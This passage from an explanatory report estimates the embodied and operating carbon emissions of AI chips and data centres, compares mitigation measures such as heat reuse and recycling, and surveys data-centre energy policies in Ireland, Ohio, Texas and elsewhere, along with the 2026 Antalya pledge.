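emissions per card = chip area × 1.97 kg per cm² + memory × 1.84 kg per gigabyte + 33 kg.

For an H100, with about 8.1 cm² of processor and 80 gigabytes of memory, this gives 16 + 147 + 33 = 196 kg. Memory on new cards has grown by around 30% a year. The model's estimate is probably too low for the newest cards, because its figure for chip area comes from older factories with simpler processes.

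Emissions per calculation are falling, however. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, report that Google's Ironwood chip causes 3.7 times less carbon per calculation than its predecessor, counting both manufacture and use. The arrangement of a processor's parts also affects its emissions. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, estimated that doubling a processor's computing units and memory raises embodied emissions by 141% if the parts are side by side and by 89% if they are stacked.

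### One supercomputer on two grids

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) studied a section of the French supercomputer Jean Zay with 1,456 H100 chips. It spread the emissions from making each type of equipment over that equipment's expected life.

| Equipment | Emissions from making it (tonnes) | Expected life (years) | Emissions per year (tonnes) |
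|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and AI chips | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Data storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Cooling | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Power equipment | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Total | 2,169 | – | 176.2 |

This section of the supercomputer uses 10,299 MWh a year, so

embodied share = 176 t ÷ (176 t + 10,299 MWh × carbon intensity).

At France's 21.7 g per kWh, generating the electricity emits 224 tonnes a year, and embodied emissions are 44% of the total. At the world average of 435 g, the electricity emits 4,480 tonnes and the embodied share is 4%. The equipment is the same in both cases, but its share is larger in France because total emissions are 91% lower.

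Léobet and colleagues give 46% for France because they also count 18 tonnes a year from leaking refrigerant and diesel generators. They leave out the building, which is over 50 years old. If the servers lasted five years instead of ten, embodied emissions would rise to 251 tonnes a year, or 53% of the total.

Other studies also find that embodied emissions make up a larger share of the total when electricity is cleaner. *Green500* (2026) estimates embodied emissions of 23 g per chip-hour for another H100 cluster, compared with 40–500 g from electricity. The embodied share is therefore 37% on the cleanest supply and 4% on the dirtiest. For Ironwood, Huang and Patterson put the share at 8% with location-based accounting and 23% with market-based accounting, which credits Google's clean-power purchases.

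Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* attributes 23% of emissions from all data centres in 2025 (66 of 286 million tonnes) to manufacturing and construction. This share is much higher than Jean Zay's 4% with world-average electricity, partly because it includes buildings. Allianz expects the embodied share to approach 50% by 2030 if grids get cleaner quickly.

### Chip factories use dirty electricity too

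Some embodied emissions come from electricity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, reported 49.6 million tonnes of emissions in its *2025 Sustainability Report*. The electricity it buys accounts for 23% of that total, factory gases and other direct sources for 4%, and suppliers and other companies in its value chain for 73%. These figures cover all of TSMC's chips, not just those for AI.

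Renewables supplied 20.1% of TSMC's electricity in 2025, but only 11.4% at its factories in Taiwan. Taiwan's grid emitted 467 g per kWh that year, just 12% less than in 2016 (Central News Agency's *Taiwan's Power Emission Factor Drops to 0.467*, 2026). Gas and coal generated 83% of Taiwan's power, and the last nuclear reactor closed in May 2025 (Eco-Business' *Taiwan misses 2025 renewable target as coal power remains above goal*). TSMC aims to get 60% of its electricity from renewables by 2030, while Greenpeace reports that the government plans about 26 GW of new gas plants by 2035.

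Where a server is made can therefore change its footprint, even if its design stays the same. *Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (2026) estimates that making an ordinary Dell server emits 1,518 kg in Taiwan, 1,163 kg in Japan and 1,018 kg in South Korea.

The electricity used to make AI chips caused 453,600 tonnes of emissions in 2024, according to Greenpeace figures reported by Taipei Times (2025). That is about 2% of the emissions that Xie and colleagues estimate came from running AI data centres. But Greenpeace projects that chipmakers' electricity use for AI could grow by as much as 170-fold between 2023 and 2030, to roughly 37 TWh. At 2024 emissions per unit of electricity, that would cause 17 million tonnes of emissions. This is a campaign group's upper estimate, and it equals about a quarter of the 68.7 million tonnes that Xie and colleagues project for running AI data centres in 2030.

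### Reusing servers and recycling their metals

Generative AI could create 1.2–5 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030, according to research cited in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026). The upper figure averages 0.5 million tonnes a year, less than 1% of the 62 million tonnes of electronic waste the world produced in 2022. Just 22.3% of that waste was documented as collected and recycled, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a projection that the rate will fall to 20% by 2030.

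Reuse prevents more waste than recycling because it avoids making a replacement. *E-Waste-Bench* cites estimates that keeping servers for one more year would avoid 62% of the projected AI waste, and reusing their modules would avoid 42%. Operators can also give old chips less demanding work. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system that runs a large language model on $60 processors. The paper assigns no new manufacturing emissions to reused chips, which is reasonable if their owners would otherwise have scrapped them.

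Keeping an old AI chip in use can increase emissions, because new chips do much more work per kilowatt-hour. On Google's location-based figures, the older TPU v5p causes 712 g of operating emissions for every billion billion calculations. The newer Ironwood causes 195 g, plus about 17 g from its manufacture. Replacing the older chip cuts emissions by 70% if the amount of computing stays the same. Keeping it would be better for the climate only on electricity about 30 times cleaner than that of Google's current grids. The benefit of longer use is clearer for racks, cooling and power equipment, whose efficiency changes less.

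Recycling metals saves materials but little carbon. In NVIDIA's estimate, memory and other integrated circuits cause 77% of the board's emissions. A recycler can recover gold and copper from them, but new chips still have to be manufactured. Cooling, mechanical and electromechanical parts account for about 15%, so making all of them from emission-free recycled metal would cut the board's emissions by at most about 15%.

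### Heating buildings with data-centre heat

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which operators usually release into the air. The Jean Zay supercomputer sends about 6,500 MWh of heat a year to a district heating network, enough for around 1,500 new homes. Léobet and colleagues say this is 37% of the energy used, but 6,500 MWh is 30% of the 21,864 MWh they give for the whole supercomputer.

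If this heat replaces gas boilers that emit 225 g per kWh of heat, it avoids about 1,460 tonnes of emissions a year, three times the 474 tonnes caused by Jean Zay's electricity. If that electricity had the world average emissions of 435 g per kWh, it would cause about 9,500 tonnes, and heat reuse would offset 15% of them. The saving is much smaller if the heat replaces electric heat pumps running on clean power.

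Temperature, season and location limit heat reuse. Jean Zay's cooling water leaves the servers at 36°C, which is much too cool for many older heating networks, so they would have to warm it with heat pumps. Up to 80% of the energy becomes useful heat in winter, but few buildings need heating in July. A 1 GW campus reusing 30% of its energy could heat about 600,000 new homes, but many of the largest AI campuses are in warm or sparsely populated places such as west Texas. Heat reuse is most promising for smaller data centres in cold cities that already have heating networks.

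### Reprocessing spent nuclear fuel

Used reactor fuel still holds about 90% of its potential energy, according to Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026). In the standard process, called PUREX, a plant dissolves the fuel in nitric acid and uses a solvent to separate out the uranium and plutonium. The plant seals most of the remaining radioactive material in glass for disposal. Manufacturers can mix the plutonium with uranium to make new fuel, known as MOX.

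France reprocesses more than 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. MOX supplies 10% of France's nuclear electricity, and recycling cuts the country's use of natural uranium by up to 25%. Recovering most of the remaining energy would require fast reactors, which can use the type of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly leave unused.

Recycling nuclear fuel saves very little carbon because the fuel's footprint is already low. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put nuclear power's median emissions at 12 g per kWh, including construction and fuel. Even if uranium supply caused all of these emissions, using 25% less uranium would save only 3 g per kWh. A reactor also generates about the same electricity with recycled fuel as with new fuel.

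The case for reprocessing therefore depends on fuel and waste. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Recycling Reconsidered* (2026) says that reprocessing can reduce the volume of spent fuel by up to 80% and its radiotoxicity by 90%. It could also supply fuel for advanced reactors and reduce US dependence on foreign enriched uranium. If reprocessing made the public more willing to accept nuclear power, it might indirectly help new reactors open.

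Cost is a strong objection to reprocessing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance acknowledges that cheap uranium and expensive plants have historically made it uneconomic. In 2003, Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard estimated that uranium would have to cost about $360 per kilogram (over $600 in today's money) for reprocessing to compete with direct disposal, even if reprocessing cost only $1,000 per kilogram of spent fuel. Advanced methods might be cheaper, but no company has shown this at commercial scale.

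Reprocessing also separates plutonium that governments or thieves could use in nuclear weapons. A tonne of spent fuel contains roughly 10 kg of plutonium, and international inspectors treat 8 kg as enough for one bomb. Intact spent fuel is much harder to steal because it is highly radioactive. Supporters of reprocessing reply that most countries with nuclear weapons obtained the material in other ways, that US rivals already reprocess fuel, and that newer methods can keep the plutonium mixed with other elements. These newer methods make theft harder but may not stop a government from separating out the plutonium.

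A US reprocessing plant would also take decades to process the existing waste. The country has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel and adds 2,000 tonnes a year, according to Joule Post. A plant with the capacity of France's La Hague could process 1,700 tonnes a year, so the stockpile would keep growing. The waste left after reprocessing would still need permanent disposal.

The US has no commercial plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. The government stopped commercial reprocessing in the 1970s after India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a civilian reactor. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but reactor owners were soon paying the government to dispose of their fuel and had little reason to pay for recycling too (Power Magazine). In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that made recycling and reprocessing national policy (Power Magazine).

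In April, the Department of Energy (2026) asked companies for proposals to design, build and operate plants that recycle spent nuclear fuel. It had already awarded five companies $19 million for research (Nuclear News, *DOE awards $19M to advance SNF recycling*, 2026). The department also wants states to host campuses that could combine fuel storage or recycling with power plants and data centres (Utility Dive). *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) reports memoranda with five states. But the proposed permanent disposal site at Yucca Mountain remains stalled, and spent fuel is still stored at 80 sites.

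### Recycling solar panels, wind blades and batteries

Clean-energy equipment also has embodied emissions. The IPCC's 2014 median estimates were 48 g of CO2-equivalent per kWh for large solar farms and 11 g for onshore wind, though newer solar panels usually have lower emissions. Recycling can reduce the need for new metals and glass, but purifying silicon causes a large share of a panel's emissions, and recyclers rarely recover silicon pure enough for new panels.

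Solar panel waste is still small because most solar farms are new. The International Renewable Energy Agency projected in 2016 that it could add up to 78 million tonnes by 2050. EU law requires recovery of 85% of the weight of collected panels. The United States has no equivalent national rule, and its National Renewable Energy Laboratory has estimated that recycling a panel costs $15–45, compared with $1–5 to landfill it.

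About 85–90% of a wind turbine's mass is steel, copper and other material that recyclers can already process. The blades are harder to recycle because they contain glass fibre set in resin that doesn't melt. Cement kilns can burn shredded blades in place of some fuel and raw material, but landfill is often cheaper.

Batteries can add noticeably to the footprint of solar power. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) gives a range of 30–500 kg of embodied emissions per kWh of battery capacity and uses 100 kg. At 100 kg, the 16 GWh of overnight storage needed by 1 GW of solar-powered data centres would have embodied emissions of 1.6 million tonnes. Spread over 15 years, this adds about 12 g per kWh of electricity used. Recycling can recover lithium and copper, but many grid batteries contain no nickel or cobalt, so the recovered metals may not cover the cost of recycling. EU rules require recyclers to recover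 50% of the lithium by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2031.

### Carbon savings compared

The table gives rough savings for each kilowatt-hour a data centre uses. The solar figure assumes that recycled materials cut the emissions from making panels by a quarter.

| Measure | Saving (g per kWh) | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing gas power with wind | about 380 | The wind power is additional |
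| Reusing heat | 67 | Replaces gas boilers at Jean Zay's rate |
| Recycling solar panels | up to 12 | The site runs on solar power |
| Using servers for ten years instead of six | 5 | Older servers are as efficient as new ones |
| Reprocessing nuclear fuel | up to 3 | The site runs on nuclear power |
| Recycling server metals | about 1 | Recycled metal causes no emissions |

Using servers for longer would save about 1.2 million tonnes in 2030 if it applied to all 250 TWh that Xie and colleagues project for AI data centres. The net-zero grid path would save 20.4 million tonnes. Heat reuse could save almost 17 million tonnes if every site matched Jean Zay, but most sites have no suitable heating network nearby.

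Hardware improvements matter relatively more as grids get cleaner. A saving of 5 g per kWh is about 1% of the world average carbon intensity, but 12% of Jean Zay's combined operating and embodied emissions. Cleaner electricity for chip factories would cut some of the remaining emissions without recycling.

Water and land use can remain high even when carbon emissions are low. Allianz estimates that data centres used 814 billion litres of water in 2025, about three-quarters of it through electricity generation. Wind and solar farms use little water while they run, though solar farms need a lot of land. Nuclear plants need a lot of water for cooling, as do some data centres and chip factories.

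## Should energy policy treat AI differently from other uses of electricity?

Governments have good reasons to set extra conditions for very large new electricity users where carbon has no price and grid connections are scarce. Most of these reasons apply to any such user, whether it is an AI data centre or a steelworks. Several governments already have such rules, but the requirements differ widely, and most are too new to show any effect on emissions.

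There are three main positions on this question. Some people want policy to treat all uses of electricity alike, so that the government cleans up the power supply and customers decide how to use it. Others want special duties for large new users because their demand is so big, fast-growing and concentrated. A third group wants to limit the growth of data centres until clean supply catches up, or to ask whether particular uses of AI justify the power they consume.

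### Neutrality between uses

Under a neutral policy, the government taxes or caps carbon, makes clean plants easier to build and leaves the rest to customers. Many economists support the general principle. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including former Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen, signed a statement calling for a rising carbon tax to replace less efficient regulations. Its reasoning applies to every use of electricity, although the statement was not about AI.

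The main argument for treating all uses of electricity alike is that a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whether the power ran a chatbot or a steel mill. Officials also know much less than customers about what each use is worth.

A carbon price would change which power plants companies build more than it would change how much AI they run. At $190 a tonne, the value Muller used, a gas plant that emits 400 g per kWh would pay $76 for each MWh. That exceeds the construction cost of onshore wind power, about $55 per MWh, so it would make many more wind farms profitable. But $76 is only 5–7% of the $1,100–1,400 that a data centre earns from each MWh. If the price elasticity of demand for AI is about one, AI use would fall by a similar percentage.

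Other users would cut back more. An aluminium smelter needs about 14 MWh to make a tonne of metal, which sells for around $3,000, or $210 per MWh used. The same charge would take more than a third of the smelter's revenue. Supporters of neutrality accept this result, because AI's customers would be paying for the damage and the smelter's customers would not. But if the smelter moved to a country with coal power and no carbon price, world emissions could rise.

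### When carbon has no price

The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity but no national carbon price, which is the first half of the neutral policy. A 100 MW data centre supplied by gas plants causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year. At $190 a tonne, this causes about $67 million of damage a year, and neither the data centre nor the gas plants pay for it. Without a carbon price, treating all users alike lets them all pollute for free, and the fastest-growing users add the most emissions.

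Supporters of neutrality can reply that governments should price everyone's carbon, because charging only data centres would ignore identical emissions from a steel mill. This is a sound objection to a permanent special rule, but a weaker reason to do nothing in the meantime, since Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a carbon price and data centres are opening now. Requiring data centres to add clean power is cruder than a carbon price, but a state or a regulator can often do it without Congress.

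The case for treating AI like other uses of electricity is much stronger in the European Union, which caps power plants' emissions, although the cap may not offset all of AI's extra emissions.

### Competition with heating, transport and industry

Pricing carbon does not determine who gets a scarce grid connection. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, reports in its *Connect Update* (2026) that the rapid growth of data centres risks delaying connections for other projects that are critical for decarbonisation, and that Britain has no way to put strategically important users first. Ofgem also says that many projects in the queue will probably never be built and are holding up those that are ready.

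The table compares what one kilowatt-hour does in a heat pump, an electric car and a data centre. It assumes that the heat pump delivers 3 kWh of heat and replaces a gas boiler, that the electric car uses 0.18 kWh per kilometre and replaces a petrol car emitting 170 g per kilometre, and that the data centre's work replaces no other source of emissions.

| Use of 1 kWh | Change in emissions with clean power (g) | Change in emissions with gas power (g) |
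|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | −675 | −275 |
| Electric car | −940 | −540 |
| Data centre | 0 | +400 |

If a data centre buys clean power that heat pumps would have used, the heat pumps usually keep running, and a gas plant supplies the extra electricity. Emissions then rise by 400 g per kWh, as they would for any other new load. The loss is greater when the data centre takes their grid connection, because the heat pumps may then not be installed.

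Suppose a 100 MW data centre uses capacity that could have served 50,000 heat pumps, each adding 2 kW to peak demand and delivering 12,000 kWh of heat a year. With gas power, the heat pumps would have cut emissions by 55,000 tonnes a year, while the data centre adds 350,000 tonnes. With clean power, the data centre adds no emissions, but the heat pumps would have cut them by 135,000 tonnes a year. Competition for grid connections therefore affects emissions even when the electricity is clean.

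An auction would not solve this, because the data centre could easily outbid the households. Even a carbon price of $190 a tonne on the boilers' gas would add only about $128 to the value of each MWh used in a heat pump, far less than a data centre earns from the same electricity. Some supporters of neutrality would let the data centre win and spend the proceeds on more grid capacity. That works if the new lines open quickly, but British and American projects often wait for years.

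The campaign Stop Dirty Data Centres, citing a London Assembly report, argues that data centres have delayed new homes by taking the available grid capacity. But keeping data centres off the grid may lead them to use gas instead. Ofgem counted about 117 active cases of users seeking gas connections, from first enquiries to formal applications. It believes that most of the increase in such cases comes from data centres hoping to open before their grid connection is ready.

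### Special duties for large new loads

Supporters of special duties for data centres want them to bring clean power, pay for the equipment they need, or use less electricity in emergencies. In World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), Evan Tachovsky, the institute's chief data and AI officer, supports clean power for data centres, full disclosure of their energy use and a requirement that companies pay for their own grid upgrades. Noel Cunniffe, the head of Wind Energy Ireland, whose members would build many of the wind farms, backs Ireland's requirement for additional renewables.

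The argument for treating AI differently is that data centres add demand faster and in a more concentrated way than most other new users. A 100 MW site uses as much electricity as about 350,000 electric cars, each driven 14,000 km a year. Demand from the cars grows gradually across hundreds of thousands of addresses, while the data centre can reach full demand at one address in two or three years. In Ireland, data centres caused 85% of the growth in electricity demand from 2015 to 2023, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). They account for roughly half of metered consumption in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

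A large project can also leave other customers paying for infrastructure built to serve it. If a utility builds a power line for a 1 GW campus that never opens, households may pay for the line for decades. This risk justifies deposits and minimum payments even on a grid with no emissions.

Critics object that other growing loads do not face the same demands. Buyers of electric cars, for example, do not have to pay for new wind farms. But an electric car replaces petrol, so unlike a data centre it usually cuts emissions, even when gas plants charge it. Electric cars also face some conditions of their own. Since 2022 Britain has required new home chargers to be able to shift charging to off-peak hours, which suits a small load that affects the grid mainly through when it draws power.

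The objection is stronger when data centres are compared with other large users. A 100 MW steel furnace and a 100 MW data centre need similar lines and can cause the same power-plant emissions, yet Ireland's rule covers only the data centre. The CRU's reason is that data centres grow unusually fast, draw nearly constant power and cluster together. A regulator could write these features into the rule directly, so that it applied to any user that had them. The regulator could then give credit to a furnace that replaces a coal-burning one. A rule based on size, speed of growth and fuel replaced would cover most AI data centres without depending on what their computers do.

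### Six sets of rules

The requirements for a new data centre depend heavily on where it opens. The table lists the main ones in six places. The details for Ohio come from a utility tariff and those for Texas from a state law, both adopted in 2025.

| Place | Who must comply | Main condition | Clean-power requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | New data centres of about 1 MW or more | Generation or storage to match the site's full demand | 80% of annual use from additional Irish renewables |
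| Ohio (Ohio Power's area) | New data centres above 25 MW | Payment for at least 85% of the power they reserve | None |
| Spain | Applicants competing for scarce capacity | Ranking by sustainability criteria | No fixed share |
| Singapore | New data centres | Selection by the government | High efficiency and low emissions |
| US federal orders | Large users on six regional grids | Connection rules written by each grid operator | None |
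| Texas | New users of 75 MW or more | Fees, disclosure and power cuts in emergencies | None |

BloombergNEF compared policies in 17 markets on simplicity, burden on developers, speed of connection and effect on the climate. It concluded that most are too new to judge how long data centres will wait for a connection or how the policies will affect emissions. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which supports clean energy, commissioned the study, but the caution is justified because a rule adopted in 2025 may not affect a working data centre until 2028 or later.

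### Ireland's 80% requirement

Ireland has the most demanding clean-power rule of the six. Under the policy the CRU published in December 2025, new data centres must meet at least 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable power generated in the country. They have six years to reach that share. They must also provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most power they can draw from the grid, and must sell its output in the wholesale market.

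If the renewables displace gas power at 400 g per kWh, the rule eventually cuts the added emissions of a 100 MW site from 350,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. With no rule, the site would add 7 million tonnes over 20 years. The rule would reduce that to 1.4 million if all the new wind and solar farms opened with the data centre, but only to about 3.1 million if they all opened at the end of the six-year delay.

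The test of additionality is simple to check but imperfect. A wind farm can't count if it has ever had a contract under one of the state's support schemes. But a data-centre company could sign up a planned wind farm that would otherwise have won such a contract. Ireland would then gain extra wind power only if the state found another project to support, and it might not find one quickly because so many wind farms are waiting for planning decisions.

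The rule also does not cover most of the growth that planners expect. The CRU cites a forecast that data centres' share of Irish demand will rise from 22% in 2024 to 31% in 2034, but that forecast counts sites that already have connection contracts. Philip Lee explains that applications made before the decision stay under the 2021 rules, which had no 80% requirement.

Developers may meet the separate requirement for generation by building gas plants, as BloombergNEF expects, and the emissions would depend on how many hours those plants ran. The CRU does not set an emissions limit because it believes it has no legal power to do so. It enforces its policy mainly through a site's grid connection. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) describes new generation, renewables and location as criteria for judging applications, and Philip Lee adds that grid operators can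 later reduce a site's maximum draw if its plants do not perform.

### Ohio's minimum payments

Ohio's tariff deals with a different problem, companies reserving far more power than they will use. For up to 12 years, a new data centre above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power it has reserved, even if it uses less. A developer that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW therefore pays as if it used 85 MW.

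After Ohio Power introduced the tariff, its queue of proposed projects fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. This is some of the best evidence that any of these policies works, but it shows only that the tariff reduced applications. Some of the missing projects were probably speculative and would never have used electricity. Others may have moved to another state or switched to on-site gas.

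A shorter queue could lower or raise emissions. The utility can plan for demand that will really appear and avoid building unneeded gas plants. But it may also connect the remaining data centres sooner, and the tariff doesn't require them to bring clean power.

### Choosing between applicants in Spain and Singapore

Where grid capacity is scarce, a government can rank applicants instead of serving them in the order they apply. Spain ranks them by sustainability criteria, while German grid operators give more weight to how ready a project is for construction. Neither considers price, according to BloombergNEF, but the French utility EDF does when it offers sites to data centres.

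Ranking applicants by sustainability gives companies a reason to compete on clean power, but it compares them only with one another. If a grid has room for three data centres and only three apply, even the worst gets a place unless the government also sets a minimum standard.

Singapore chooses which data centres to approve and also limits their total capacity. It stopped approving new ones in 2019 and later began to invite applications for a limited amount of capacity. In the first round, in 2023, it chose four operators to share about 80 MW. Applicants have to run efficient, low-emission sites that serve national objectives.

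The pause also moved demand elsewhere. Many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which gets much more of its power from coal than Singapore does. The pause therefore lowered Singapore's own emissions but may not have lowered the world's.

### Federal and Texas rules

US federal policy is mainly about connecting large users quickly and deciding who pays. The main regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), says its current orders follow a proposal that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, sent it in October 2025 (FERC, 2026). Wright's department wanted a national rule, but in June 2026 FERC told six regional grid operators to write their own policies (Goldberg, 2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, estimates that a national rule would have taken two to five years. The law firm Linklaters notes that the orders do not cover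 utilities outside the six regions.

PJM, Virginia's grid operator, had proposed that in a shortage it would cut power first to large users who had not brought matching new generation. It had reason to worry about shortages, since its auction for 2027–28 fell 6,600 MW short of what it needed, according to the compliance consultancy Certrec. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026) says that the decision leaves the matter largely to the states.

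In American law, the disagreement over whether to treat AI differently from other uses of electricity thus becomes a dispute about discrimination. Data-centre companies also argue that utilities discriminate against them. Utility Dive reports that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood wants standard connection terms for large users, like those that already protect power plants from unfair treatment.

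On 16 November the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other proposals deal with flexible demand, users who bring their own capacity, and clearer cost information. A joint review could help planners match a data centre with a nearby wind farm, or equally with a gas plant.

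Most of the remaining federal debate is about electricity bills. Ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not settle who pays for grid upgrades (Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026). The Energy Department wants customers who create the need for new power plants to pay for them, even if a project is later delayed or cancelled (Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). FERC commissioner Judy Chang has argued for a minimum charge on large users who rely on the transmission system.

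None of these cost rules requires clean power. BloombergNEF warns that in many US regions a data centre told to bring its own generation can pay for a new gas plant. Rules that require data centres to bring their own generation can therefore differ about fivefold in the emissions they allow. Meeting 1 GW of constant demand with a combined-cycle gas plant that emits 390 g per kWh would cause about 3.4 million tonnes of emissions a year, while following Ireland's 80% rule and using the same plant for the rest would cause about 0.7 million.

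Texas law applies to all large new users, whatever they do with the power. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and accept power cuts in an emergency. The state's grid operator has also begun to study applications in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. BloombergNEF has found no evidence yet that this speeds up connections. The rules address duplicate applications and blackouts but not carbon. In 2026 the governor paused data-centre approvals, adding a limit on growth to a previously permissive system.

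Some states are starting to go further. *Clean Power Rules Meet the Grid* (Morrison, 2026) describes a new clean-power order for large data centres in Massachusetts. Developers who dislike such an order can build in another state, which limits what any one state can achieve.

### Calls for a pause

Campaigners in Europe want governments to temporarily stop approving large data centres. More than 100 organisations support a moratorium, according to Euronews' *En Europe, plus de 100 organisations réclament un moratoire* (2026), and local groups planned protests in London, Paris, Berlin and elsewhere on 6 and 7 November. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) argues that resources are already scarce and that the world needs to use less energy. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025.

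The climate argument for a pause is strongest where new demand grows faster than clean supply. Carter and colleagues' results imply that added US demand will cause 500–600 g of emissions per kWh in 2030, even after allowing for new clean plants built in response. At that rate, delaying 1 GW of data centres by a year would avoid 4.4–5.3 million tonnes of emissions. No other policy in this section could have as large an effect before 2030, because the others depend on plants that developers have yet to build.

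A government could limit growth without banning it, by letting data centres use only the clean power left over after other demand has grown:

room for data centres = growth in clean generation − growth in other demand.

In the United States in 2025, wind and solar generation grew by 87 TWh. If data centres accounted for about 36 TWh of the 119 TWh increase in total generation, other users accounted for 83 TWh. The rule would have left data centres the remaining 4 TWh of wind and solar growth. In Ireland it would have left them about 360 GWh, roughly half their actual growth of 690 GWh.

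However, the rule gives data centres wind and solar power only after all other new users. If all new users had shared the American wind and solar power in proportion to their growth, data centres could have used 26 TWh. Anyone who prefers the stricter version has to explain why a new air conditioner or shopping centre should come first. Heat pumps and electric cars have a good claim to priority because they replace fossil fuels, but many other new uses don't.

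A pause can also move data centres instead of preventing them. Suppose a site would have used gas power at 400 g per kWh, but its developer builds it on a grid where a coal plant emits 900 g. If more than 44% of the cancelled demand moves in this way, total emissions rise:

break-even share = 400 ÷ 900 = 44%.

Moving from a coal-heavy grid to a cleaner one would instead reduce emissions. A pause that covers only grid connections may also lead developers to build gas plants on site. To prevent this, the government would have to pause the data centres themselves.

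Some opponents of a pause argue that it would delay clean power. BloombergNEF attributes part of the record growth in US clean power to data centres. This argument will matter more in the 2030s than it does now, because permits, grid connections and equipment currently limit American wind and solar farms more than a lack of buyers does.

The European campaign is calling for a pause where it would save relatively little carbon. Under the emissions cap, if a cancelled data centre in Germany leaves more allowances for a cement works, much of the saving disappears. The campaigners' complaints about housing, noise, water and energy bills don't depend on the cap. *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki, 2026) describes the protests as led by local communities, which often have such concerns.

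### The American ballot measures

American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on 3 November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, which proposed various restrictions on construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. *Protests across Europe to call for freeze on new large data centres* (Euronews, 2026) presented European protests planned for later that week as the backlash reaching Europe after the US midterm elections, but campaigners had planned them before the vote.

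These votes are good evidence that data centres are unpopular where residents have organised against them. They do not show how the whole country would vote on a national pause, because measures reach the ballot mostly in places already in dispute over a data centre. Local votes also can't limit AI's total electricity demand, because a developer turned away by one town can look for another, and may choose a remote site with its own gas plant, where fewer neighbours would object.

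### Judging what the computing is for

Some opponents of data centres ask whether AI deserves the power at all. Stop Dirty Data Centres wants construction to stop until the public has decided democratically how AI and data centres should serve people and the planet. The campaign's objections include surveillance, military uses and addictive services. Godfrey (2026), in *Stop Dirty Data Centres*, similarly asks in the title what the rush is.

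Governments sometimes treat one use of electricity differently from others. In 2022 New York paused new permits for two years for fossil-fuel plants that powered certain kinds of cryptocurrency mining, and British Columbia stopped connecting new cryptocurrency mines to its grid. Both could single out these mines because they have only one use.

An AI data centre can switch in seconds from medical research to generating video clips, and no company publishes how it divides its power between uses. An official who approved a data centre for one purpose could not easily check whether the operator kept to it. A regulator could require companies to disclose this information, or a government could tax wasteful services directly, but either would be more an AI policy than an energy policy.

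People who want officials to rank uses of electricity by value have to accept that the ranking could also favour AI. In March 2026 the British government consulted on using new legal powers to identify strategically important electricity users. The government could put hospitals, railways and heat networks first, or it could decide that AI is essential to economic growth.

### The Antalya pledge

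The main international agreement on AI's energy use, the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, is voluntary. The COP31 presidency and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched it on 16 November 2026 at the climate summit in Türkiye. It had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments that morning, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026). Its first supporters include governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups (ITU, 2026).

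Signatories agree to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, for example by increasing the share that runs on zero- and low-emission energy. Other clauses cover a suitable division of grid costs and the reuse, recycling and responsible disposal of equipment. Governments can also choose further commitments from an annex, including to "progressively require" clean power for AI infrastructure and to adopt guidelines or purchasing rules on repair, recycling and electronic waste.

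COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* states that its aims are voluntary and "create no new obligations". Its clause on clean power sets no minimum share and no deadline. A signatory could fulfil the clause while burning more fossil fuel. If its data centres' electricity use grew from 100 TWh, half of it clean, to 300 TWh, 70% of it clean, their fossil electricity would rise from 50 to 90 TWh.

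The World Resources Institute welcomed the pledge's direction but criticised its lack of accountability. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said the real test would be implementation. The pledge could still matter if governments turn its clause on requiring clean power into national law, as Ireland has in effect done through its connection rules. Signatories will review their collective progress at each annual climate summit from COP32 in 2027 until 2030.
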